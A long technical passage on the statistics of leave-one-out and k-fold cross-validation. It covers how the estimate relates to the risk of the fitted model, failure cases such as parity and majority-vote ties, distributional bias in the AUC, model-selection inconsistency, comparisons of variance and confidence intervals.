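The general theorem assumes a correct linear model with normal noise of constant variance, fitted by least squares and judged by squared loss. Once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate and the risk of the predictor in hand are independent. The proof has three steps:

1. Adding a linear function of the inputs to all the labels shifts every fitted predictor by the same function, so the errors on the deleted points do not change. The cross-validation estimate therefore depends only on the residuals of the full fit.
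2. The risk in hand depends only on the fitted coefficients.
3. In this model, the residuals and the fitted coefficients are independent.

The theorem implies that a cross-validation estimate computed from the same inputs with fresh labels would estimate our predictor's risk exactly as well as our own estimate does. It holds for any number of folds, including n.

The inputs are also random, so they could in principle make the estimate correlate with the risk of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues showed that this correlation tends to zero when n and p grow in proportion, because the variance in that risk due to the labels is of order 1/n, while the variance due to the inputs is only of order 1/n².

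To check this, they simulated 100 data points with 20 independent standard normal inputs, used ten folds, and drew 2,000 sets of labels for each set of inputs. The cross-validation estimate had a correlation below 1% with the risk in hand and 8.5% with the average risk of the ten predictors that cross-validation tested. Penalising large coefficients (ridge regression) raised the correlation with the risk in hand to at most 15%. That correlation was also small for logistic regression, a standard classification method, though larger than for least squares.

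The practical loss is modest in this design. By the formulas in their proof, the risk in hand has a standard deviation of about 0.09σ² across sets of labels, and the leave-one-out error has one of roughly 0.2σ². Because the two are nearly unrelated, their variances add, and the typical error is about 0.22σ² when estimating the risk in hand, compared with 0.2σ² for the expected risk. Both errors are far larger than the leave-one-out bias of 0.003σ².

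The same theorem shows that this defect is shared by Mallows' Cₚ (a formula that adds a penalty to the training error), common bootstrap estimates, and a hold-out estimate if the user later retrains on all the data. A user who needs the risk of one particular predictor can keep a test set and deploy the predictor trained without it, but this leaves fewer points for training.

Lei later clarified when the choice of target matters by comparing the expected risk at the training size with the average risk of the predictors that cross-validation tested, which varies from sample to sample. The gap between them depends on how much the risk changes when one training point is replaced. For the sample mean, replacing one point moves ȳ by order 1/n, and the loss at a typical point changes by about as much. The risk, σ² + (ȳ − μ)², changes much less, because it is nearly flat around its minimum at μ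 and ȳ is within about 1/√n of μ. Its change is therefore of order 1/n times 1/√n. Combined over n points, these changes are too small to matter beside the random error of cross-validation, which is of order 1/√n.

Lei expects something similar for many algorithms that come close to minimising the risk. This agrees with what Bates and colleagues found when they kept the number of inputs fixed and let n grow. The estimate's correlation with the fitted model's risk still tends to zero, but the differences between the targets shrink faster than the estimate's error. O'Connell and Speiser take the expected performance at the training size as the target from the outset. A user with 20 inputs and 10,000 points can safely ignore the distinction, but with only 100 points, the leave-one-out error is better read as an assessment of least squares on this kind of data than of the particular coefficients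 it produced.

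## How can an unbiased estimate be badly wrong on the sample at hand?

An average over samples can come out right because large errors in opposite directions cancel. For a symmetric algorithm, the size of those errors depends on how strongly the n losses move together. If v is the variance of a single loss ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ) and c is the covariance between two of them, then

Var(LOO(S)) = v/n + (1 − 1/n)c

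With a fixed predictor and n fresh test points, the covariance c between two losses would be zero, and the variance of the average loss would shrink like 1/n. In leave-one-out, c can be as large as v, the variance of a single loss, and then the average of all n losses has the same variance as one loss.

### Parity

Suppose each label is 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin flip regardless of the input. The algorithm counts the ones in its training data and predicts 1 for every input if the count is odd, and 0 if it is even. Its risk is always 1/2, because any prediction of a new coin flip is wrong half the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set this case as an exercise.

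Take a sample with labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Deleting a 1 leaves two ones, so the algorithm predicts 0 and is wrong. Deleting a 0 leaves three ones, so it predicts 1 and is wrong again. The leave-one-out error is 1. If the last label had been 0, all five predictions would have been right and the error would have been 0.

In general, the algorithm is right about a deleted point exactly when the deleted label has the same parity as the sum of the others, which happens when the whole sample contains an even number of ones. This condition is the same for every i, so the algorithm gets either all n deleted points right or all of them wrong. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0 on half of all samples and 1 on the other half. Its average is 1/2, exactly the expected risk at size n − 1, yet the estimate is off by 1/2 on every sample, however large n is.

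Each test is unbiased on its own, because the deleted label is a coin flip that the predictor has not seen. But here c = v = 1/4, so the other n − 1 tests add no information. The risk is stable, at 1/2 before and after any deletion, but the predictions are not, because deleting an example labelled 1 reverses all of them.

Pahikkala, Movahedi and colleagues (2021) showed that the theory of error-detecting codes gives the exact number of labellings of a fixed data set on which one algorithm can have zero cross-validation errors. For leave-one-out on n points with binary labels, this is at most half of the 2ⁿ labellings. If two labellings differ only at point i, deleting i leaves the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same prediction for i in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The parity rule, which predicts whichever label makes the total number of ones even, reaches this limit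 without learning anything.

### Majority vote

Unlike the parity rule, predicting the more common label is a sensible baseline. Devroye and Wagner (1979) arrived at it in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* through a common kernel rule, which labels an input by a vote among the training points within a distance r. If r is larger than the spread of the data, every training point votes on every input, so the rule predicts the majority label everywhere.

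Suppose leave-one-out is used to test a majority classifier on 100 labels, 50 A and 50 B. Deleting an A leaves 49 As and 50 Bs, so the classifier wrongly predicts B. Deleting a B makes it wrongly predict A. An exercise on aimacode, a companion site to a standard AI textbook, asks students to explain why the majority classifier scores zero every time on 100 positive and 100 negative examples, when one might expect about 50%.

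| Labels in the sample | Prediction for a deleted A | Prediction for a deleted B | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 A, 48 B | A | A | 0.48 |
| 51 A, 49 B | A | A | 0.49 |
| 50 A, 50 B | B | A | 1.00 |
| 49 A, 51 B | B | B | 0.49 |

If the labels are fair coin flips, the risk is again 1/2 and we can calculate the error of the estimate exactly. With n = 100, the probability of a tie is C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰, or about 0.080. A tie puts the estimate off by 1/2, a squared error of 1/4. On all other samples the estimate is the proportion of the rarer label, whose squared distance from 1/2 contributes 1/(4n) on average. So the mean squared error is

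0.0796 × 0.25 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.022

The root-mean-square error is about 0.15. An independent test set of 100 points would have 0.05.

The estimate is still unbiased. On the 92% of samples without a tie, it is always below 1/2 and averages 0.457, but on the other 8% it is 1.00, which brings the overall average to 1/2. The correlation between any two of the losses is only 0.08, but with 4,950 pairs that is enough to triple the typical error compared with uncorrelated losses.

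The leave-one-out estimate improves slowly with more data. The probability of a tie is about √(2/(πn)), so the mean squared error falls like 0.2/√n, compared with 0.25/n for a test set. With 10,000 points, the root-mean-square error is 0.045 for leave-one-out and 0.005 for the test set. Devroye and Wagner used the tie to show that no bound covering every distribution can shrink faster than their guarantee for this kernel rule, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). For any ε below 1/2, the probability that the leave-one-out estimate misses the risk by more than ε is at least the probability of a tie.

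Other rules have this problem too. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* proves that for every non-constant empirical risk minimiser, some distribution makes the mean squared error of leave-one-out at least of order 1/√n. Such a distribution could place all the data on one input where two predictors in the class disagree, and assign the labels by coin flips. To minimise its training error, the algorithm then has to predict the majority label.

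A leave-one-out error of 100% on balanced data is at least easy to recognise as an artefact. With a smaller r, the kernel rule takes a separate vote in each region, so a tie in one region distorts the leave-one-out tests only in that region. Ties in different regions are largely unrelated, so their effects tend to average out.

### Distributional bias

The tie is an extreme case of what happens at every deletion. Removing a high label lowers the average of the rest, and removing a low one raises it. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this "distributional bias" and study its effect on scores that pool the n predictions, mainly the AUC.

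Suppose 10 of 20 patients are ill, and a model ignores its inputs and outputs the proportion of ill patients in its training data. When we leave out an ill patient, the output is 9/19, or 0.474. When we leave out a healthy one, it is 10/19, or 0.526. Every ill patient therefore gets a lower score than every healthy patient, and the leave-one-out AUC is 0. The AUC should be 1/2, because in use the model would give everyone the same score. Austin and colleagues show that the training set leaks the left-out patient's label by using a model that outputs minus the proportion, which gets an AUC of 1.

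This is consistent with the identity E[LOO(S)] = Rₙ₋₁, which applies to an average of losses, each measured on one fresh point. The pooled AUC compares scores from different predictors, and the shift between those predictors depends on the held-out labels.

R² combines an average loss with a pooled score. It is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of the mean, and the mean's error is usually calculated from the full sample, which makes it a training error. When the model is itself the sample mean, this gives R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))², or −0.041 with 50 points. Estimating the mean from 49 points accounts for −0.020 of this, so about half of the shortfall comes from comparing a leave-one-out error with a training error.

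Austin and colleagues tested ordinary models on simulated data sets with random labels and 20 random inputs. Most sets had at least 250 points, and the share of positive labels varied from 10% to 90%. Because the labels were random, a fair AUC would average 0.5. Under leave-one-out, penalised logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests (averages of many decision trees) and five-nearest-neighbours each averaged 0.48. The AUC fell furthest below 0.5 for models whose predictions stay close to the training mean. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0 at the heaviest penalties and 0.48 at the lightest.

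Their correction, rebalanced leave-one-out, also drops a random point with the opposite label to the deleted one from each training set. With our 20 patients, every training set would have 9 ill and 9 healthy patients, so the proportion would no longer reveal the deleted patient's label. On the random data, this brought the average AUC of logistic regression back to about 0.5. With numerical labels, exact balance is usually impossible, so they drop the point that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it. This only partly works, raising the median R² on random data from −0.016 to −0.009.

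They also applied the correction to 49 public classification data sets, each cut down to 50 points. The median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Plain leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0 on several of the sets, while the rebalanced version never fell below 0.4. In four reanalyses of published medical predictors, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021. The simulations are better evidence than these results, because nobody knows the true AUC on real data and a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. But an AUC of 0 is very unlikely to be right, because a model that ranks every pair the wrong way round would be perfect if we reversed its ranking.

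The bias can also change which model a user picks. When Austin and colleagues predicted complications of cancer immunotherapy, selecting by leave-one-out AUC led to a weak penalty, while selecting by rebalanced AUC led to a much stronger one. K-fold cross-validation tends to err the other way, towards penalties that are too strong. Nested deletion does not help if the outer round is plain leave-one-out, because the pooled predictions still come from shifted training sets.

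In *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one contributor replied that the issue had long been known and that the traditional remedy was to leave out two points. The same contributor expected the bias to be smaller for smooth losses, and smaller still for the difference between two models tested on the same data. That seems fair, and it suggests that the correction is mainly worth using for small samples with pooled rankings or yes-or-no predictions.

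### Picking the lowest score

Even if each leave-one-out error is reliable, the lowest of many can be far below the true risk. Suppose 100 classifiers each ignore the data and assign labels by their own coin flips, and we test them on 100 points whose labels are also coin flips. Each classifier has a risk of 1/2, and its leave-one-out error is off by about 0.05, as its error on a fresh test set of the same size would be. The lowest of the 100 errors averages 0.375, so reporting it would mean claiming over 62% accuracy for a classifier no better than chance.

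If the errors in the scores are roughly normal, the lowest of M scores is on average at most √(2 log M) standard deviations too low. In practice the candidates are usually similar, so their errors tend to be correlated and this bias is smaller. Arlot and Celisse note that the remedy is Stone's nested deletion.

The winning candidate can be the right choice even when its score is optimistic. To judge the choice, we need to know how the candidates' errors differ, which Stone worked out in the 1977 note on Akaike's criterion.

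### Leave-one-out and Akaike's criterion

Hirotugu Akaike had proposed choosing between statistical models by taking the log-likelihood at the fitted parameters, L(θ̂), and subtracting the number of parameters p. Stone considered models f(y | x, θ) fitted by maximum likelihood and scored each deleted point by its log-density, so that higher is better. For large samples,

Σᵢ log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ̂(S∖i)) ≈ L(θ̂) − p

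Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-density of point i at θ̂, and let H be the matrix that measures the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak.

1. At the full fit the gradients add up to zero. Deleting point i upsets the balance, and the fitted parameters move by about −H⁻¹gᵢ.
2. This lowers the log-density at the deleted point by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, because the fit no longer bends towards that point.
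3. Summed over all n points, the loss is the trace of H⁻¹ Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.
4. If the model is true, Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ is close to H in large samples, so the trace is close to that of a p × p identity matrix, which is p.

Stone described the derivation as heuristic and stressed that its last step assumes the model is true. If the model is false, the correction may not equal p.

The same note compares two nested models, both true, where the larger has d unneeded parameters. These raise the log-likelihood by half of a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, and leave-one-out subtracts d for them. Stone presented the comparison as showing how the criterion favours the simpler model, which it does, but it still selects the larger model whenever the chi-squared variable exceeds 2d. This has probability 0.157 with one unneeded parameter and 0.135 with two, regardless of n.

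### Too many variables, for ever

Shao (1993) proved in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* that, in linear regression, the probability that leave-one-out selects the model with the best predictive ability does not converge to 1 as n grows. When several candidates contain all the relevant variables, the probability that it chooses one with unnecessary variables does not go to zero.

Each needless variable raises the expected squared error by about σ²/n, because the model has to estimate one more coefficient. When two models are both correct, the random part of the difference between their leave-one-out errors is also of order 1/n. The noise therefore shrinks at the same rate as the difference we want to detect, so a larger sample doesn't make that difference easier to detect.

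Shao's remedy was to leave out more points, and to let the proportion left out tend to 1. The paper calls this "a somewhat shocking discovery", since it is the opposite of leaving out one. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, gives a formula that makes it less mysterious. Leaving out d points at a time acts like adding a penalty of λσ²/n per coefficient to the training error, with

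λ = n/(n − d) + 1

For leave-one-out, the penalty λ on each variable is about 2, as in Akaike's criterion. It grows without limit only if the held-out fraction of the data, d/n, tends to 1. Training on the small part that remains exaggerates the error that unnecessary variables add, which makes the best model easier to pick out.

Shao tested this with 40 data points and five coefficients, including an intercept. Some of the true coefficients were zero, and each method chose among all 31 possible models. The table shows how often each method chose exactly the right variables in 1,000 runs.

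| Coefficients that are zero | Leave-one-out | Leaving out 25 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.4% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 80.1% | 96.5% |
| 0 | 98.5% | 94.8% |

When one coefficient was zero, leave-one-out included the needless variable in 18.9% of runs, close to the 15.7% in Stone's calculation. In the last row, every variable is needed, and leaving out 25 observations does slightly worse than leave-one-out because it sometimes drops a variable.

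With 40 points, including a needless variable adds about 2.5% of the noise variance to the expected error, which someone who only wants predictions may not notice. The mistake would matter much more to a scientist who wants to know which variables have an effect.

### When leave-one-out chooses well

*Asymptotic Optimality for C_p, C_L, Cross-Validation and Generalized Cross-Validation* (Li, 1987) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion six years before Shao's proof. It gave conditions under which choosing by leave-one-out is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of the chosen estimate's squared error to that of the best candidate tends to 1. The error is measured against the true average response, without the noise in the labels.

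Shao's 1997 paper explains why both are right. Li's conditions require n times the expected error of every candidate to grow without limit. This rules out a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients, because its error is of order 1/n. The conditions suit problems in which every candidate is an approximation, such as fitting polynomials to a curve that is not a polynomial. The candidates then differ by more than the noise of order 1/n, so leave-one-out can distinguish them. In that setting, a heavier penalty can select models that are too simple.

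Li's result also assumes that each deletion has little effect on the fit. Shao gives an example with many groups of r observations each and a choice between one common mean and a separate mean for each group. Let Δ be the variance of the true group means. Separate means predict better when Δ exceeds σ²/r, but leave-one-out selects them only when Δ exceeds σ²/(r − 1), because it estimates the held-out observation's group mean from the other r − 1 observations. With pairs of observations and Δ between 0.5σ² and σ², leave-one-out almost certainly makes the wrong choice when there are many groups.

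Choosing between models is often easier than estimating the risk of either, as Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, shows by splitting the cross-validation estimate for squared loss into three parts:

- the average squared noise in the labels, which is the error of the best possible predictor on this sample and varies by about n^(−1/2)
- the excess error of the fitted model, of size n^(−2γ), where a larger γ means that the method learns faster
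- a cross-term between the noise and the model's mistakes, of size at most about n^(−1/2−γ)

Wager assumes that γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. With γ = 0.4 and 10,000 points, and ignoring constants, the three sizes are 0.01, 0.0006 and 0.00025. The noise is much larger than the excess error, so we learn almost nothing from the estimate about how good this particular model is. But the noise is the same for every model tested on the same data, so subtracting one estimate from another cancels it and leaves mostly the difference in excess error. If one method learns faster than the other, or its excess error is smaller by a constant factor, the probability of choosing it tends to 1.

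In a simulation with 1,600 points and 10 inputs, Wager compared random forests with boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many small decision trees one at a time. The forests were clearly more accurate. Over 1,000 repetitions, the cross-validation errors of the two methods had almost the same distribution, so it would have been impossible to tell from either error alone which method was better. But when the two errors were compared within each repetition, the forests consistently had the lower one.

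Shao's negative result falls exactly on the boundary of Wager's assumption. A correct linear model with a fixed number of coefficients has γ = 1/2, so the excess error and the cross-term are both of order 1/n. The shared noise still cancels, but the cross-term is as large as the difference we are trying to detect.

### Data that are not independent

All of the above assumes independent points. As we saw, the identity no longer holds when records are duplicated or one patient is scanned repeatedly, and the estimate is then usually too low. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. If a sample contains 500 scans of 50 patients and the model will be used on new patients, the remedy is to delete all of a patient's scans together, which gives 50 separate tests instead of 500. The documentation for *LeaveOneOut* in the Python library scikit-learn lists versions that leave out whole groups.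 In a time series, neighbouring observations can reveal the deleted one in the same way, so we would have to remove the observations around it too. If the model will be used only on new scans of the same 50 patients, though, deleting single scans may be the more realistic test.

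## Does leave-one-out vary more than k-fold cross-validation?

Leave-one-out has low bias for most algorithms, but whether it varies more than k-fold cross-validation depends on the algorithm and the loss. For a sample mean judged by squared error, it varies slightly less than k-fold with any smaller number of folds, while for a majority vote on evenly balanced labels it varies far more. Statisticians commonly recommend five or ten folds as a better compromise because they take leave-one-out to have high variance, which is not true in every case.

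### Where the belief came from

An early paper, *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983), compared leave-one-out with the bootstrap, a family of methods that retrain the algorithm on samples drawn with replacement from the data. One experiment trained a linear discriminant, which separates classes with a straight line, on 14 points from two overlapping classes. Over 100 such datasets, the risk exceeded the training error by 0.096 on average. The leave-one-out estimate of this gap averaged 0.091 and the ordinary bootstrap estimate averaged 0.080, so leave-one-out was less biased. But the leave-one-out estimate had a standard deviation of 0.073, against 0.028 for the bootstrap.

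In two of the five experiments, both with 20 points, the leave-one-out error estimated the risk less accurately than the uncorrected training error did, with mean squared errors of 0.0148 against 0.0134 in one and 0.0280 against 0.0184 in the other. Efron concluded that leave-one-out is nearly unbiased, "but often with unacceptably high variability, particularly if n is small". None of the five experiments included five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, so they could not show that leave-one-out varies more than those methods.

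Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, compared different numbers of folds. Kohavi ran the decision-tree program C4.5 and naive Bayes more than half a million times on real data sets. For choosing between models, he recommended ten folds with similar class proportions in each, even when there is enough computing power for more. Martin and Hirschberg (1996), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, examined conflicting claims about methods of estimating error and preferred cross-validation with ten folds "or greater".

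Kohavi's study revived Efron's interest in the problem. Efron and Tibshirani's *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (1997) proposed the .632+ bootstrap, which mixes the training error with the error on points missing from each bootstrap sample. The name comes from the share of the original points that a bootstrap sample contains, about 63.2%. The more a rule overfits, the less weight the method gives to its training error. In 24 experiments, the root-mean-square error of the .632+ bootstrap was typically 0.78 times that of leave-one-out.

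Efron and Tibshirani also concluded that five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation vary less than leave-one-out, and cited Leo Breiman and Philip Spector, who had found this for unstable prediction rules in a 1992 study. Efron and Tibshirani's own results for the one-nearest-neighbour rule are less clear. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate over 200 samples.

| Data | Leave-one-out | Five-fold, run once | Five-fold, averaged over ten random partitions |
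|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points, 5 inputs | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| 14 points, 5 inputs, random labels | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 20 points, 2 inputs | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| 20 points, 2 inputs, random labels | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.117 |

A single run of five-fold varied more than leave-one-out in three of the four cases. With 200 samples, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 5%, so these differences mean little. Averaging five-fold over ten partitions brought its standard deviation 8% to 18% below that of leave-one-out, but took 50 fits, compared with 14 or 20 for leave-one-out.

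Efron, Kohavi and Tibshirani all counted misclassifications, and a small change in the training data can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Efron and Tibshirani expected their bootstrap smoothing to make little difference under squared error, where a small change in the prediction changes the loss only slightly.

### The overlap argument

The usual explanation for the high variance starts from a formula. Let F₁ and F₂ be the average losses on two different folds. For a symmetric algorithm,

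Var(CVₖ(S)) = (1/k) Var(F₁) + (1 − 1/k) Cov(F₁, F₂)

Training sets overlap more as the number of folds grows. With 100 points, the two training sets in two-fold cross-validation share no points. Any two training sets in ten-fold share 80 of their 90 points, and in leave-one-out they share 98 of 99. The predictors therefore become more alike and their errors tend to rise and fall together, so the covariance between folds should grow. Nachum and colleagues called this reasoning intuitively appealing but knew of no rigorous treatment of it.

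The argument omits the covariance between losses on points in the same fold, which is part of Var(F₁) in the formula. In two-fold cross-validation, the same predictor is tested on all 50 points in a fold, so their losses depend on the same training set. O'Connell and Speiser calculated the total covariance. With t training points, each one usually moves the predictor by about 1/t, so a training point shared by two tests adds an amount proportional to 1/t² to the covariance of their losses.

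With 100 points and two folds, half of all pairs of tests share 50 training points and the other half share none. Dividing the number of shared points by the square of the training set size gives 50/50² = 0.02 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.01. In leave-one-out, nearly every pair shares 98 points, which gives 98/99², also about 0.01. If we count each test's pairing with itself, the average is exactly 1/n for every k. Two losses can also covary because each test point helps to train the predictor that is tested on the other, but the average of this effect does not depend on k either.

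So the overlap alone is no reason to expect more folds to increase the variance. But this calculation adds up the effects of single training points, so it can fail when the effect of one point depends strongly on the others.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance from the n losses is unbiased for every distribution. This makes it hard to use the losses to compare the variance at different values of k.

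For leave-one-out, the parity rule gives a short proof. Suppose an unbiased estimator of the variance existed that used only the n losses.

1. A classifier that always predicts A, on data where every label is A, has losses that are all 0. The variance of its leave-one-out error is 0, so the estimator must return 0 when it receives n zeros.
2. The same classifier on data where every label is B has losses that are all 1, again with variance 0. The estimator must therefore return 0 when it receives n ones.
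3. On coin-flip labels, the parity rule gets either every deleted point right or every one wrong. The estimator then always returns 0, but the true variance is 1/4.

The difficulty for general k is similar. The covariance matrix of the n losses contains only three different values: the variance of one loss, the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation error is its expected square minus the square of its expectation. We observe the square of the error, but to estimate the square of its expectation without bias we would need two losses known to be uncorrelated, and any two of the n may be correlated.

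*Minimization and estimation of the variance of prediction errors for cross-validation designs* gives an example in which an unbiased estimator exists, and presents it as contradicting a claim in the literature. The theorem rules out only an estimator that is unbiased for every distribution, so the example does not contradict it.

### When leave-one-out varies least

O'Connell and Speiser start from the fact that each data point has two roles, since it tests one predictor and helps to train others. Let V(z) be the expected loss on z as a test point, averaged over training sets. Let T(z) be the change in the expected risk from having z in the training set, multiplied by the size of that set. To first order,

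Var(CVₖ(S)) ≈ Var(V(z) + T(z))/n

Here k matters only through the size of the training sets, because in any k-fold scheme every point is tested once and has the same total weight in training. The full identity is exact at every sample size and adds terms for the joint effects of two or more points. The approximation holds only if the variance from these joint effects shrinks faster than 1/n.

When it does, the remaining differences between values of k are small, and O'Connell and Speiser trace them to two sources. One is split noise, the variance due to the random choice of partition. Leave-one-out has none, because there is only one way to split n points into n parts. The other is sampling variance, which would remain even if we averaged over every partition. If sampling variance does not increase with the size of the training set, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme,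 up to terms smaller than 1/n². O'Connell and Speiser expect this of well-behaved algorithms but construct exceptions.

The sample mean shows how small the differences can be. Let W be the sum of squared deviations of the labels from their own fold's mean, and B the sum of squared deviations of the fold means from the overall mean, counted once per point. Leaving out a fold moves the mean of the remaining points away from that fold, which multiplies its deviation by k/(k − 1). So

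CVₖ(S) = (1/n)(W + (k/(k − 1))² B)

For normal labels with variance σ², W and B are independent, and the variance of the estimate is exactly

(2σ⁴/n²)(n − k + k⁴/(k − 1)³)

The standard deviation falls as k rises. With 100 points, it is 0.1510σ² for two folds, 0.1448σ² for five, 0.1440σ² for ten and 0.1436σ² for leave-one-out. Going from ten folds to leave-one-out reduces it by only 0.3%.

O'Connell and Speiser checked their theory on simulated data with a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training points. With 250 points, the variance fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out for both squared error and the Brier score (the squared error of a predicted probability). But the variance of the AUC was lower with five folds than with ten, because ordinary k-fold compares only pairs of cases in the same fold.

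The same theory helps to explain the nearest-neighbour results of 1997. Averaging over ten partitions divides the split noise by ten but does not change the sampling variance. For 20 points with informative labels, the variance of five-fold was 0.144² = 0.0207 with one partition and 0.122² = 0.0149 with ten, which implies split noise of about 0.0065 and a sampling variance of about 0.0142. The variance of leave-one-out was 0.0177, so sampling variance seems to have risen when the training sets grew from 16 points to 19, which violates the condition under which leave-one-out varies least. Each nearest-neighbour prediction depends on a single point, and whether that point is the nearest depends on where all the others are, so we expect large joint effects.

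### When leave-one-out varies most

Majority vote on coin-flip labels is a more extreme case. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* gives its mean squared error as

1/(4n) + (1 − 1/k) Cov(F₁, F₂)

and, with m = n/k points in each fold, gives the covariance exactly:

Cov(F₁, F₂) = 2⁻ⁿ Σⱼ C(m − 1, j)² C(n − 2m, ⌊(n − m)/2⌋ − j), where j runs from 0 to m − 1

The mean squared error is of order √k/n, and leave-one-out is the worst choice. For large n, two folds are best, with a mean squared error of about 1/(4n) + 1/(2πn), which is 1.64 times that of n fresh test points. With 100 points, the formula gives the following root-mean-square errors.

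| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 100 fresh test points | 0.050 |
| Two-fold | 0.064 |
| Five-fold | 0.070 |
| Ten-fold | 0.078 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.150 |

Leave-one-out does so badly because of ties. The error on a fold of one label is always 0 or 1, and in a tie it is 1 for every fold, because each deleted label is in the minority among the rest. Removing a larger fold from a nearly balanced sample reverses the majority more often, but the fold can contain both labels. For example, if a fold of 50 labels has 27 As and 23 Bs, and the other 50 labels have a B majority, the rule gets 27 of the 50 wrong, which is close to the true risk of 1/2.

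The lower bound for non-constant empirical risk minimisers is of order 1/√n for leave-one-out and √k/n for k folds. For each k, Nachum and colleagues also constructed an algorithm whose k-fold estimate is no better, up to a constant factor, than a hold-out estimate from a single fold.

These results don't contradict O'Connell and Speiser's exact identity, but the approximation from which k dropped out fails here. When the labels are fair coin flips and the training sets have an odd number of points, V(z) is 1/2 for either label and the risk is always 1/2, so T(z) is 0. The first-order variance is therefore zero, and all the variance comes from joint effects.

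The conflict disappears when the labels are unbalanced. If 60% of labels are A and the sample has 1,000 points, the probability of a tie is roughly one in 30 billion. The rule then almost always predicts A, whichever points we delete, so the number of folds hardly matters.

Another difference is that O'Connell and Speiser study the variance of the estimate, while Nachum and colleagues study its distance from the risk of the predictor trained on all n points. This cannot explain the disagreement, because for majority vote on coin flips that risk is always 1/2 and the estimate is unbiased, which makes the two measures equivalent.

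In another example from Nachum and colleagues, leave-one-out is far more accurate than five-fold cross-validation. Each input is a random list of d whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is prime, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers modulo q. The algorithm picks at random from the sets of weights that fit its training data. With d = 90, q = 11 and 100 points, the full sample almost always determines the weights, so the risk is 0. Five-fold trains on only 80 points, which leave at least 11¹⁰ possible sets of weights, so it almost always picks a wrong one and estimates a risk of about 0.91. This estimate varies little from sample to sample but is almost as wrong as possible. Leave-one-out trains on 99 points and almost always finds the right weights, so it estimates the risk correctly. Nachum and colleagues conclude that no number of folds is best for every problem.

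Variance is little reason to avoid leave-one-out when the loss is smooth and no single training point can change the algorithm's output much. The old warning about high variance makes more sense for small samples, 0-1 loss and rules whose predictions are easily reversed, as in Efron's experiments.

### Confidence intervals

The simplest interval treats the n losses as if they were independent. If s is their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

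LOO(S) ± 1.96 s/√n

With 20 mistakes on 100 points, s is 0.40 and the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28. In 2020, Pierre Bayle and colleagues proved that intervals of this kind are valid for large samples if the algorithm is stable enough, including for leave-one-out. The interval is for the average risk of the predictors that cross-validation tested, and this average changes from sample to sample.

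Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou proved a different limit theorem in the same year. According to O'Connell and Speiser, it concerns the expected risk at the training size and lets the number of folds grow with n. An interval for this expected risk must account for randomness in both the training sample and the test points, so its width depends on the variance of V(z) + T(z), while Bayle and colleagues need only the variance of V(z). O'Connell and Speiser prove a similar theorem that explicitly includes leave-one-out.

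The two variances agree to first order when an algorithm minimises the same smooth loss used to evaluate it, because near the minimum a small change in the predictor barely affects the risk. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and evaluated by log-loss is an example. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with the Brier score, however, the terms involving T(z) made up 45% of the first-order variance. An interval that left them out would cover the expected risk in about 85% of large samples instead of 95%.

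The n losses alone are not enough to estimate those terms. In 2025, Cai and colleagues proposed bootstrapping the whole procedure, but this can take thousands of fits. Repeating k-fold with new partitions cannot replace the bootstrap, because the spread of the results reflects only the randomness of the split.

Neither theorem concerns the risk of the predictor trained on the full sample, although the three targets are close for a stable algorithm and a large sample. Bates and colleagues found that the simple interval covers that risk too rarely in small samples. They proposed a nested form of cross-validation that widens the interval but requires many more fits.

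Majority vote is an example of how the interval can fail without stability. On a tied sample, s = 0 and the interval is the single point 1, although the risk is 1/2. Because of these ties and the ordinary misses, the 95% interval covers the risk on about 86% of samples of 100 coin flips. With 10,000 flips, coverage rises to about 94% because ties are rarer.

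## When is the leave-one-out error provably close to the risk?

The leave-one-out error is provably close to the risk when deleting one training point rarely changes the algorithm's predictions. Rogers and Wagner proved the first bound of this kind in 1978, for rules such as nearest neighbours. Later work covers more algorithms or gives stronger guarantees, but many of the bounds are too loose to be useful for samples of ordinary size.

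### Two kinds of stability

Let z be a fresh data point. An algorithm has hypothesis stability β if deleting a training point changes the loss at z by at most β on average:

E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

Under 0-1 loss, the left side is at most the probability that the two predictors disagree at z. Error stability compares only the two risks:

E|R(A(S)) − R(A(S∖i))| ≤ β

Hypothesis stability implies error stability with the same β, because the change in risk is an average of the changes in loss. The reverse does not hold, since increases at some inputs can cancel decreases at others.

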